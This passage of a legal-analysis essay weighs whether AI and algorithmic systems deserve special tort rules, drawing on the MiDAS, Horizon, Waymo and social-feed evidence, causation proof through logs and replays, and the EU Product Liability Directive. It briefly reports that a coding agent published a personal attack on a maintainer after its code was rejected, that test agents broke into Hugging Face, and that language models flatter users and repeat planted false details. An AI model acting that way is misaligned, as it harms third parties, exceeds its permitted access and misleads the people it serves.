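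Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that the state auditor found fraud upheld in only 8% of appeals. That figure alone could exaggerate the problem, since innocent people are probably more likely to appeal. But the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024) gives an error rate of 93%, which comes from the state's later review of cases that the computer had decided alone. In cases where staff had played some part, the state reportedly found that 44% were wrong. That is still terrible, but it is less than half the rate for the same software without staff. (Staff may also have handled clearer cases, so the comparison doesn't prove that they caused the improvement.)

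The goal also mattered. Michigan had been through the worst of the 2008 recession, and its unemployment agency owed the federal government US$3.8 billion in 2010, so the agency had a strong reason to recover money.

The state argued that the claimants could not get damages. The Michigan Supreme Court ruled against it in 2022, and the state agreed to pay US$20 million. The settlement left out some people whom the state had wrongly accused, because it covered only those who first lost money after a cut-off date (Michigan Public, 2022). Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants* (2024) reports that the state admitted it had failed to have a person double-check the computer's conclusions.

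### The missing money that was never missing

Horizon, which Fujitsu supplied to the British Post Office, was an ordinary accounting program for recording sales and cash. Its bugs made money appear to be missing from local branches. One bug froze the screen while a branch was recording a delivery of cash, and each further press of "enter" silently recorded the delivery again. Four presses recorded £8,000 as £32,000, so the branch seemed to have lost £24,000.

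The Post Office made the self-employed postmasters who ran these branches pay for the shortfalls, and prosecuted many of them for theft or false accounting. The Independent's *The Post Office scandal in numbers* reports about 1,000 wrongful prosecutions. Scottish Legal News' *At least 13 suicides linked to Post Office Horizon scandal* reports that at least 13 people may have killed themselves because of the scandal, and at least 59 more contemplated suicide.

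There is no error rate for Horizon comparable with the one for MiDAS, and a low rate would not have been reassuring. If a network handles 40 million transactions a week and the software gets one in 10 million wrong, about 200 branches a year will show a false shortfall. These errors are a nuisance if the organisation investigates each one, but if it assumes the software is right, it will wrongly treat about 200 people a year as thieves.

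In 2019 the Post Office settled with 555 postmasters for £57.75 million. Days later a High Court judge found that bugs in Horizon could and did cause false shortfalls, and in 2024 an Act of Parliament quashed hundreds of convictions. The public inquiry published the first volume of its report in July 2025. Newsio's *At least 13 postmasters may have taken their own lives* (2025) quotes the inquiry's finding that the Post Office "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate", although some employees there and at Fujitsu knew that a later version of Horizon had bugs. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Post Office Horizon Inquiry Volume 1 Rapid Read* (2025) lists the inquiry's remit, which includes the Post Office's prosecution strategy, what executives knew and when, and the government's oversight.

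A strict rule for learned systems would have missed all three programs. But they are famous because they went wrong, so they aren't evidence of how often simple software does harm. Payroll programs pay millions of people correctly every month and get little attention. All three programs were deployed in the same way, by an institution that treated a computer's output as proof of a debt and left the person to show otherwise. The Dutch tax authority did much the same thing with a learned system. It used a self-learning risk model to choose parents for checks on their childcare benefits, and officials then demanded ruinous repayments from thousands of families, often over small mistakes.

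### Cars without drivers

The best evidence that a learned system can be safer than what it replaces comes from Waymo, whose driverless taxis depend heavily on machine learning. The latest large comparison in a peer-reviewed journal is *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), by Kusano and colleagues, including Waymo researchers. It covers 56.7 million miles without a human driver, up to January 2025, and compares Waymo's crash rates with human rates based on police-reported crashes on the same types of road in the same places. Waymo's cars had significantly lower rates of crashes involving injuries, airbag deployment or suspected serious injuries. Their rate of injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections was 96% lower (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%).

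*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that American car insurers fund. Waymo had to report even tiny scrapes to the federal government, but human drivers leave about half of all crashes unreported. So the researchers read the description of every crash and asked whether a reasonable person would have told the police. Across all companies, they judged that only 22% of 736 crashes met this standard.

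| | Crashes | Miles | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, driverless | 64 | about 50 million | 1.28 |
| Human drivers, same areas | 900,509 | about 222 billion | 4.06 |

Waymo's rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers. The gap was 76% in Phoenix and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin the two rates were about equal, though that comparison is based on very few Waymo crashes. Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did. They were also hit from behind 40% less often, though that difference could be due to chance.

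Waymo's cars avoided motorways during the study. Nearly half of their crashes happened on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes, so the two groups may not have faced the same traffic. The human average also includes drunk and distracted drivers. Teoh and colleagues think it is reasonable to compare Waymo either with how people actually drive or with how well they could drive. Many human drivers also have old cars, which insurance data help account for. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reviews a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles in which bodily-injury claims were 92% lower than for all drivers and 90% lower than for drivers of the newest cars.

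Injury figures are harder to interpret, because about half of the Waymo cars in these crashes had nobody inside. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) found that someone was injured in 28% of the more serious crashes of driverless cars from several companies, compared with 66% for human-driven vehicles. Among driverless cars with passengers the figure was 44%, so empty cars account for about 42% of the apparent difference in severity. Empty cars don't explain why Waymo crashes less often.

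Deaths are too rare for the IIHS study to say much. Human drivers in those areas had 4,895 fatal crash involvements, or 0.022 per million miles:

expected over Waymo's 50 million miles = 0.022 × 50 = 1.1

Waymo had none, but a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would also have had none about a third of the time. Waymo has since driven far more miles. In September 2026, it reported 841 fewer injury crashes over 271 million miles than human drivers would have had, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). Those figures imply about 185 injury crashes, compared with about 1,026 for human drivers.

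Even so, comparing Waymo with human drivers can't show that learned driving software is safer than hand-written software, because no company runs a comparable fleet on hand-written rules. The comparison also doesn't show that other learned systems are safe. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and in 2023 a car from Waymo's rival Cruise dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. A category covering all three companies would not describe any of them well. Cruise did not publish the mileage needed for the same comparison with human drivers.

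### Turning the ranking off, and on

Randomised experiments on social media come closer to testing the effect of an algorithm, because researchers can change the feed while the app and its users stay the same.

Guess and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, worked with Meta during the 2020 American election to study about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users. They moved some of these users from the usual ranked feed to a newest-first feed for three months. Those users spent much less time on the apps and saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, but their political attitudes and hostility to the other party did not measurably change. Bagchi and colleagues (2024) later pointed out that Meta had made emergency changes to its ranking around the election, so the comparison group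 may have had a safer feed than usual.

X's users could choose between a newest-first feed and an algorithmic one, so researchers could test the effect of switching users in either direction without the company's help. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 active American users to one feed or the other for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023.

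Turning the algorithm off changed no political attitudes, as in the Meta study, but turning it on did. Among people who had been using the newest-first feed, those who switched to the algorithm were 4.7 percentage points more likely to share Republican policy priorities and 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. On an index of all the policy and news questions, they moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). Party loyalty, hostility to the other party and users' wellbeing did not change.

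Gauthier and colleagues think the two directions differ because the algorithm showed people posts by conservative activists, some users followed those accounts, and the accounts stayed in their feeds after the algorithm was switched off. But-for causation depends on what users would think if the algorithm had never been on. Switching it off after years of use doesn't show that, so an experiment of that kind can miss a real effect. The evidence that the two directions differ isn't conclusive, though, because only 1,206 people started on the newest-first feed, and they had chosen it, so they may respond differently from everyone else.

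The experiment also changed several things at once. X's algorithm learned from data, optimized for engagement, and added posts from strangers, which the newest-first feed left out. Any of these differences could have caused the shift.

*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi et al., 2025) tested a much smaller change to the feed. Over ten days in the 2024 election campaign, 1,256 X users installed a browser extension that found posts expressing hostility to political opponents or to democratic norms and moved them up or down in the feed. Seeing more or fewer of these posts changed users' feelings towards the other party by about two points on a 100-point scale. X's own algorithm chose the posts throughout, so the difference came from which posts were promoted. An earlier experiment by Milli and colleagues (2025) also found that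 results depended on what the ranking promoted. Twitter's engagement ranking showed users more angry and hostile posts than a newest-first feed did, but ranking posts by what users said they wanted to see reduced the number of such posts.

These experiments studied adults over weeks and mostly measured political opinions. None measured an injury that tort law would recognise. The claim behind the K.G.M. verdict concerned a child's mental health over many years, and a small average effect on adults neither proves nor refutes it.

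### Mistakes that only a generator makes

Generative systems make distinctive errors, which is the strongest evidence here for treating the kind of algorithm as a warning sign. They can describe a disease that doesn't exist, an error that a dosing table can't make even if it contains a wrong number.

*Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable to adversarial hallucination attacks during clinical decision support* (Omar and colleagues, 2025) tested six language models on 300 short patient cases written by doctors, each with one invented detail, such as a fictitious laboratory test. The models repeated or elaborated on the invented detail in 50% to 82% of cases, depending on the model and the set-up. A prompt that warned against relying on unverified information cut the average rate from 66% to 44%, and the best model's rate from 53% to 23%.

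Every model in the test had this weakness, but its size depended heavily on the product and the instructions. The cases were designed to trigger errors, so the rates don't predict how often ordinary patients get false answers. Newer models may do better.

Harmful replies can also come from what developers reward. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than people did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. In experiments with 1,604 people, flattering replies made participants more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair a quarrel, yet participants rated those replies as better. A developer that trains a model on users' approval would therefore tend to make it more flattering. A feed that maximises engagement has a similar problem, even though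 it generates no text.

A model that performs well alone can also fail to help the people who use it. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean and colleagues (2025) gave medical scenarios to three language models. Working alone, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. Members of the public using the same models did so in less than 34.5% of cases, no better than a control group using whatever methods they normally would. People left out details, and the models' answers mixed good suggestions with bad ones. A regulator who tested only the models would have approved tools that didn't help these users identify conditions.

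### A trial that changes only the method

| Comparison | Method | Goal | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiDAS alone or with staff | Same | Same | Different |
| Waymo or human drivers | Software or a person | Similar | Different |
| Newest-first or ranked feed | Different | Different | Mostly the same |
| X's feed with hostile posts moved up or down | Mostly the same | Different | Same |
| Chatbot alone or with the public using it | Same | Same | Different |

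No row in the table is a comparison of systems that differ only in method. For a feed, that comparison would be between a hand-written formula and a neural network, both optimized for engagement and choosing from the same posts. Adding a second pair optimized for what users say they value would separate the effect of the method from the effect of the goal.

For the clinic, researchers could randomly assign patients to the table or the trained model. Both tools would use the same hospital records and the same dose limit, and nurses would see the same screen. If the table causes 4 overdoses per 1,000 patients and the model causes 2, the number of patients needed for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, at the usual 5% significance level, is about:

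n per tool = 7.84 × [0.004 × 0.996 + 0.002 × 0.998] ÷ (0.004 − 0.002)² ≈ 11,700

The trial needs about 23,400 patients to compare two tools for one task. Running past cases through both tools would be much cheaper, but it would measure only wrong recommendations, not whether nurses catch them.

A court could learn from a trial like this how dangerous these two tools are, and it would then have little use for the category. The category would be most useful for tools that nobody has tested, but relying on it there would be justified only if researchers found the same pattern across many different tasks. The evidence so far doesn't show such a pattern for learned systems as a whole. The case is stronger for a narrower group, language models that answer medical questions in free text, because they share a known way of going wrong. But Omar and colleagues found that a change of instructions more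 than halved the best model's errors, so a rule for the whole group would treat a developer that made the change the same as one that didn't.

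## How can contribution be proved when a system's workings are opaque?

A trial with 23,400 patients could show that one dosing tool is more dangerous than another, but an injured patient has to prove what caused a single overdose. Lawyers distinguish general causation, which is whether a thing can cause this kind of harm, from specific causation, which is whether it did so in this case. The Bendectin families needed evidence both that the drug could cause limb defects and that it had caused their own children's.

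In version C, general causation means that the clinic's chatbot can recommend 50 milligrams to a patient who needs 5. Specific causation means that it did so that day, that the nurse relied on the recommendation, and that a carefully built chatbot would have recommended a safe dose.

### What opacity hides

In a learned system, nobody can point to the part of the model that produced the 50. Kim quotes a 2022 European Commission assessment that concluded that, without new rules, victims could find it "very hard or even impossible" to link an AI system's harmful output to somebody's conduct.

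But a court needs to know only what difference the system made to the outcome, and people can often find that out without understanding the mechanism. Doctors used aspirin for some seventy years before John Vane explained in 1971 how it relieves pain. Kim similarly answers the Commission that a computation can be too complex to follow step by step and still be the fixed result of a particular model, its training data and its input.

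Judges have dealt with suspected software failures that left no trace. Ida St. John's Toyota Camry sped up and crashed in Georgia, and Toyota blamed the driver. Her experts couldn't identify the exact software error or find physical evidence of it, but they testified that errors in the code could open the throttle. In 2013, federal judge James Selna let the claim go forward because a jury could infer a defect from that testimony and the circumstances of the crash.

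Opacity affects which accusations are practical to prove. In version B, the patient says the developer should have cleaned its hospital records. An expert can test this by correcting the records, training a second model on them and comparing the two models' outputs for the patient. Retraining a large language model for one lawsuit is impractical, so the patient in version C would do better to complain about something easy to change, such as a missing instruction or dose limit.

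### Logs

Proving specific causation starts with a record of what happened. Yao prefers logs to evidence from the model's internals because research into the inner workings of neural networks is too immature to support a court's findings. In one of Yao's examples, a coding agent reportedly published a personal attack on a software maintainer in February 2026 after its code was rejected. Its operator had given it broad freedom and had not reviewed the post. A log of the instructions, the rejection and the post would show what the operator had approved, even if nobody could explain why the model produced an insult.

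A useful log for the clinic would contain the nurse's exact words, the reply, the model's version and settings, any hidden instructions from the developer, and any web pages the system consulted. It still wouldn't prove that the nurse relied on the reply. To prove that, the patient would need the nurse's testimony, or at least the drug chart, to show that the 50 appeared on the screen before the nurse filled the syringe.

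In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) propose that courts go further in interpreting this sort of evidence. Courts would treat a system's pursuit of goals as a stand-in for intent, its predictions for foresight, and its safety features for the standard of care. They would then draw a graph of how people and systems influenced one another and use it to divide the blame. The safety features are useful evidence because people chose them. The other two are less convincing. A model's ability to predict an overdose doesn't show that its developer foresaw one. The developer's own emails and test results are better evidence of what the developer foresaw.

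### Rerunning the overdose

In a replay, an expert runs the same case again with one feature changed. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce expects experts to do such experiments. For the mistyped table, one rerun is enough, and the trained model in version B will normally repeat its answer too. Kim points out that current machine learning gives the same output for the same input if all relevant conditions are the same, even when the software uses random choices, because a computer generates those by a fixed procedure.

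Chatbot developers rarely keep everything needed to reproduce one reply exactly. A hosted model's output can also vary slightly because servers process many users' requests together. For version C, the expert therefore measures how often the error occurs.

Suppose the chatbot's developer left out an instruction to check every dose against the published range. The expert runs the logged conversation 1,000 times through the shipped configuration and 1,000 times through an alternative that differs only in having the instruction. The shipped configuration gives the wrong dose in 300 runs and the alternative in 50.

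excess share = (300 − 50) ÷ 300 = 83%

The arithmetic is the same as in the relative-risk rule, but the evidence is better because every run concerns this patient, so the average can't hide differences between patients. Chance doesn't matter much either, since the 95% confidence interval runs from about 78% to 87%. With only 20 runs of each, 6 errors against 1 would give the same 83%, but the gap could easily be due to chance.

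As with the clinic's overdose rates, the excess share is only the lowest possible probability of causation. If the two versions' random choices are unrelated, the alternative would have given this patient the wrong dose 5% of the time, so the probability that the missing instruction caused the error is 95%.

A replay can also help if nobody kept a log and the developer says the nurse misread the screen. If nurses working unaided make a tenfold error once in 1,000 doses, and the chatbot makes this one in 300 of 1,000 replays, the chatbot is much more likely to be the source. If the chatbot makes it only once in 1,000 replays, the two explanations are about equally likely and the patient needs other evidence.

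Doctors would still have to judge whether the overdose damaged the kidneys. Suppose they put the probability at 60%, because an infection could also have caused the damage. The chance that the missing instruction caused the overdose and the overdose caused the damage is then 83% × 60%, or just under 50%. Jurors normally consider each requirement separately, so the patient might still win, but the developer could fairly object that the full chain of causes was not more likely than not.

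### How a replay can mislead

| Replay of the same overdose | Wrong doses per 1,000, shipped version | Wrong doses per 1,000, alternative | Excess share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full logged conversation, original model | 300 | 50 | 83% |
| Nurse's last message only, original model | 20 | 10 | 50% |
| Full conversation, model updated since the accident | 0 | 0 | None |

In the second row, the expert left out the start of the conversation, where the nurse had mentioned the patient's weight in pounds. According to the Commission's assessment, as reported by Kim, even a small change in the input can produce unpredictable results, so an expert who corrects the nurse's spelling may accidentally prevent the system's error from recurring. In the third row, the developer has fixed the fault, so the replay makes the original software look harmless. Only someone who kept the old version can run the proper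 test.

The choice of alternative can bias the test in the claimant's favour. An expert who tries 40 instructions and reports the best one has used hindsight and perhaps luck. The alternative should be one a careful developer might have chosen before the accident, and a court could ask both sides to agree on it before anyone runs the test.

Courts differ on who should bear the consequences when logs are missing. American federal judges can tell a jury to assume that lost electronic records were unfavourable to the party that lost them, but only if that party meant to deprive the other side of them. English law can be more favourable to claimants. In *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet* (2010), a ship's crew member had lost some of his hearing, and his employer had failed in its duty to measure the noise on board. The Court of Appeal held that judges should therefore view his evidence generously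 and the employer's critically.

Replays work much less well for social media. An expert could show that a different ranking would have put 200 fewer videos in front of a teenager, but nobody can observe how that teenager would have fared under it. Claims like K.G.M.'s will therefore keep depending on medical testimony, experiments on other users and the companies' own research.

### When the accident is the evidence

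A claimant can sometimes win without direct proof of how an accident happened. In *Byrne v Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell out of an upper window onto a man in a Liverpool street. He couldn't say what anyone had done wrong, but the court found for him because barrels don't normally fall out of windows unless somebody is careless. Lawyers call this *res ipsa loquitur*, "the thing speaks for itself".

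Section 3 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* contains a similar rule for products. A jury may infer that a defect caused the harm, without proof of any specific defect, if the accident was of a kind that ordinarily results from a defect and was not solely the result of something else. Under this section, the patient doesn't have to offer a reasonable alternative design.

A tenfold overdose fits the rule well, whether it came from a table, a trained model or a chatbot. The patient would have to address other explanations, such as the nurse entering a weight of 500 kilograms instead of 50, but the log would show whether that happened. The rule doesn't help much with a dose that is 15% too high, since doctors' doses can differ by that much without any malfunction. It also doesn't help much when someone says a feed harmed them by working as its designers intended.

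### The European directive

The European Union's Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) makes it easier to obtain evidence and prove a claim. It covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. (The original text said 9 December, but it was corrected in May 2026.) A program the clinic bought in 2025 stays under the 1985 directive unless an update or its own continued learning changes it so much that it counts as a new product.

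Under the Directive, software is a product whatever technique it uses. An injured person can recover for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property not used exclusively for work, and loss of private data. Purely financial losses, privacy violations and discrimination don't qualify for compensation by themselves. The Directive also excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity.

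Under the Directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. To decide what a person is entitled to expect, courts consider the product's design and instructions, its foreseeable uses, the products people will connect it to, and any ability to keep learning after release. In the recitals, which explain the articles, the European Parliament and the Council add that a manufacturer whose product can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. They also expect courts to allow for users who lose concentration, and they reject the idea that a warning can make an otherwise defective product safe. A developer therefore can't rely on a warning under the chat window that tells nurses to double-check everything.

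Manufacturers can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after release. They lose this defence if the defect came from software, an update or a missing safety update that was still within their control, as would be the case with a hosted chatbot.

A manufacturer can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific and technical knowledge. The EU's Court of Justice interpreted the same defence in the old directive as referring to the most advanced accessible knowledge, not normal industry practice. A reasonable developer's tests of a learned system may miss a fault that affects 1 patient in 10,000, but a large enough test would almost certainly find it, so the defect was discoverable and the defence should fail.

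### Evidence and presumptions

A claimant who has shown that the claim is plausible can ask the court to make the defendant disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, but can require the defendant to present the evidence in an understandable form. The recitals say this may include compiling documents that don't exist yet.

The burden of proof stays with the claimant, but Article 10 eases it in five situations:

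| What the claimant shows | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The defendant failed to disclose evidence it had to disclose | Defect |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | Defect |
| An obvious malfunction in foreseeable use caused the damage | Defect |
| The product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect | Causal link |
| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and a defect or causal link is likely | Defect, causal link or both |

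The defendant can rebut every one of these presumptions.

The patient with the tenfold overdose may not need the rule about difficulty. The recitals give an exploding glass bottle as an example of an obvious malfunction, and software that multiplies a dose by ten is a good candidate too. If it qualifies, kidney damage is typical of the defect, so the court would presume the causal link. This works the same way in all three versions.

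The versions differ when the software recommends a dose that is wrong but plausible, such as 7 milligrams instead of 5. In version A, the developer discloses the table and an expert finds the wrong entry. In versions B and C, disclosure may produce millions of numbers from which no one can tell why the dose was wrong, so the patient can argue that proof is excessively difficult and that a defect is likely. Under the recitals, the patient does not have to explain how the AI system works or how its particular features make proof harder.

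The Directive's presumption for complex cases isn't limited to AI. The recitals give machine learning as one example of complexity, along with innovative medical devices and the link between a drug and an illness. A patient harmed by a rule-based program with 40 interacting conditions could use the presumption, while someone blaming a learned formula with two numbers in it might not need it. The manufacturer is responsible for defects whatever the technique. Complexity only reduces what the claimant has to prove, and the manufacturer can rebut the presumption by showing that the software wasn't defective or didn't cause the harm.

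### Late laws

EU countries have to write the Directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and many will miss the deadline. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey from late summer, found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve countries had prepared drafts, seven had taken first steps but not published a draft, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress.

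Germany has since joined the first group. Hausding (2026), in *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, reports that its parliament was due to vote on 8 October. Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, reports that the law passed that month and applies from 9 December. Sweden will be late. The Swedish parliament's notice *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (Sveriges riksdag, 2026) gives 1 January 2027 as the proposed starting date, with a vote planned for 25 November. In Austria, a consultation on the draft closed on 12 November, but Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, complains that the government had still not put a bill before parliament five days before the deadline.

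The delay matters to injured people because one private party can't normally sue another directly under a directive. An Austrian patient would have to rely on existing national law, which judges must interpret in line with the Directive as far as they can. The patient might also be able to claim compensation from the state for its delay.

National laws may differ too, although the Directive generally forbids countries to be stricter or more lenient. Reed Smith notes that the Finnish and Swedish proposals use less demanding wording than "excessive" for how difficult proof must be. Finland is also keeping its existing rule, as the Directive allows, that manufacturers can't avoid liability by arguing that a defect was undiscoverable.

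### The AI Liability Directive

The Commission had planned to pair the Product Liability Directive with the AI Liability Directive, which would have made fault-based claims easier to prove through a presumption for AI cases. It withdrew the AI Liability Directive in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*.

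Members of the European Parliament debated in October 2026 whether to bring it back. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, said nobody calls an exploding phone charger innovative, and people hold its manufacturer liable. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already provides a full set of rules.

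The phone charger comparison is a poor argument for the withdrawn AI Liability Directive, because the Product Liability Directive already treats defective software much like a defective charger. But Kokalari's reply doesn't settle the matter either, because the AI Act regulates safety and provides no compensation. The withdrawal leaves gaps. The Product Liability Directive's presumptions don't help a patient who says a clinic used good software carelessly, since the clinic usually isn't the manufacturer. They also don't help a job applicant whom a learned system rejected because of her race, since the Directive doesn't count discrimination alone as damage.

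Van Sparrentak also wants liability rules for testing and development, which is a stronger point. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, the Directive didn't cover the company's losses because it compensates only natural persons. The developer could also argue that it hadn't yet placed the system on the market or put it into service. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist member of the Parliament, about such gaps and how hard it is to assign responsibility among the many companies that contribute to an AI system. A new law could fill these gaps without being limited to AI, for instance by extending the presumption about excessive difficulty to claims of carelessness involving any complex software.

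### Objections from defendants and claimants

Manufacturers can object that the presumptions go too far. Almost any claim about a learned system is technically complex, and the claimant has to argue, but not prove, that this makes the case difficult to prove. The court may then presume both the defect and the causal link. If each has a 60% probability and the two are independent, the chance that both exist is only 36%, yet the manufacturer loses unless it can rebut a presumption.

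The objection's arithmetic is fair, but the developer is usually the party best able to find out what happened. If it reruns the logged conversation 1,000 times on the original version and gets the right dose every time, it has strong evidence against a defect. If it has deleted that version, it is largely responsible for its own difficulty in disproving a defect. A small developer may reasonably reply that storing every version and hiring experts is expensive, even when its software was fine.

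Companies also worry about revealing trade secrets. The Directive lets judges restrict access to documents and hearings, or allow only redacted copies. A replay can reduce the problem further, because an independent expert could run the tests on the developer's computers and report the results without taking a copy of the model. Even so, Reed Smith warns that in many EU countries, legal advice from a company's own lawyers isn't protected from disclosure.

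Claimants need enough evidence to make a claim plausible before they can demand any from the company, and a patient may not know that the clinic used software. Disclosure covers only evidence at the defendant's disposal, so it doesn't help if nobody kept a log. Under the recitals, a court should presume a defect if a product lacks logging that the law requires, but that doesn't help where no law requires logging.

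The word "likely" may also help claimants less than it appears to. The recitals contrast it with national standards that demand a high degree of probability. Irish courts already decide civil cases on the balance of probabilities, so an Irish claimant gains little from the presumption unless "likely" sets a lower standard. Nicolas expects the practical effect of the new rules to become clear only with the first judgments.
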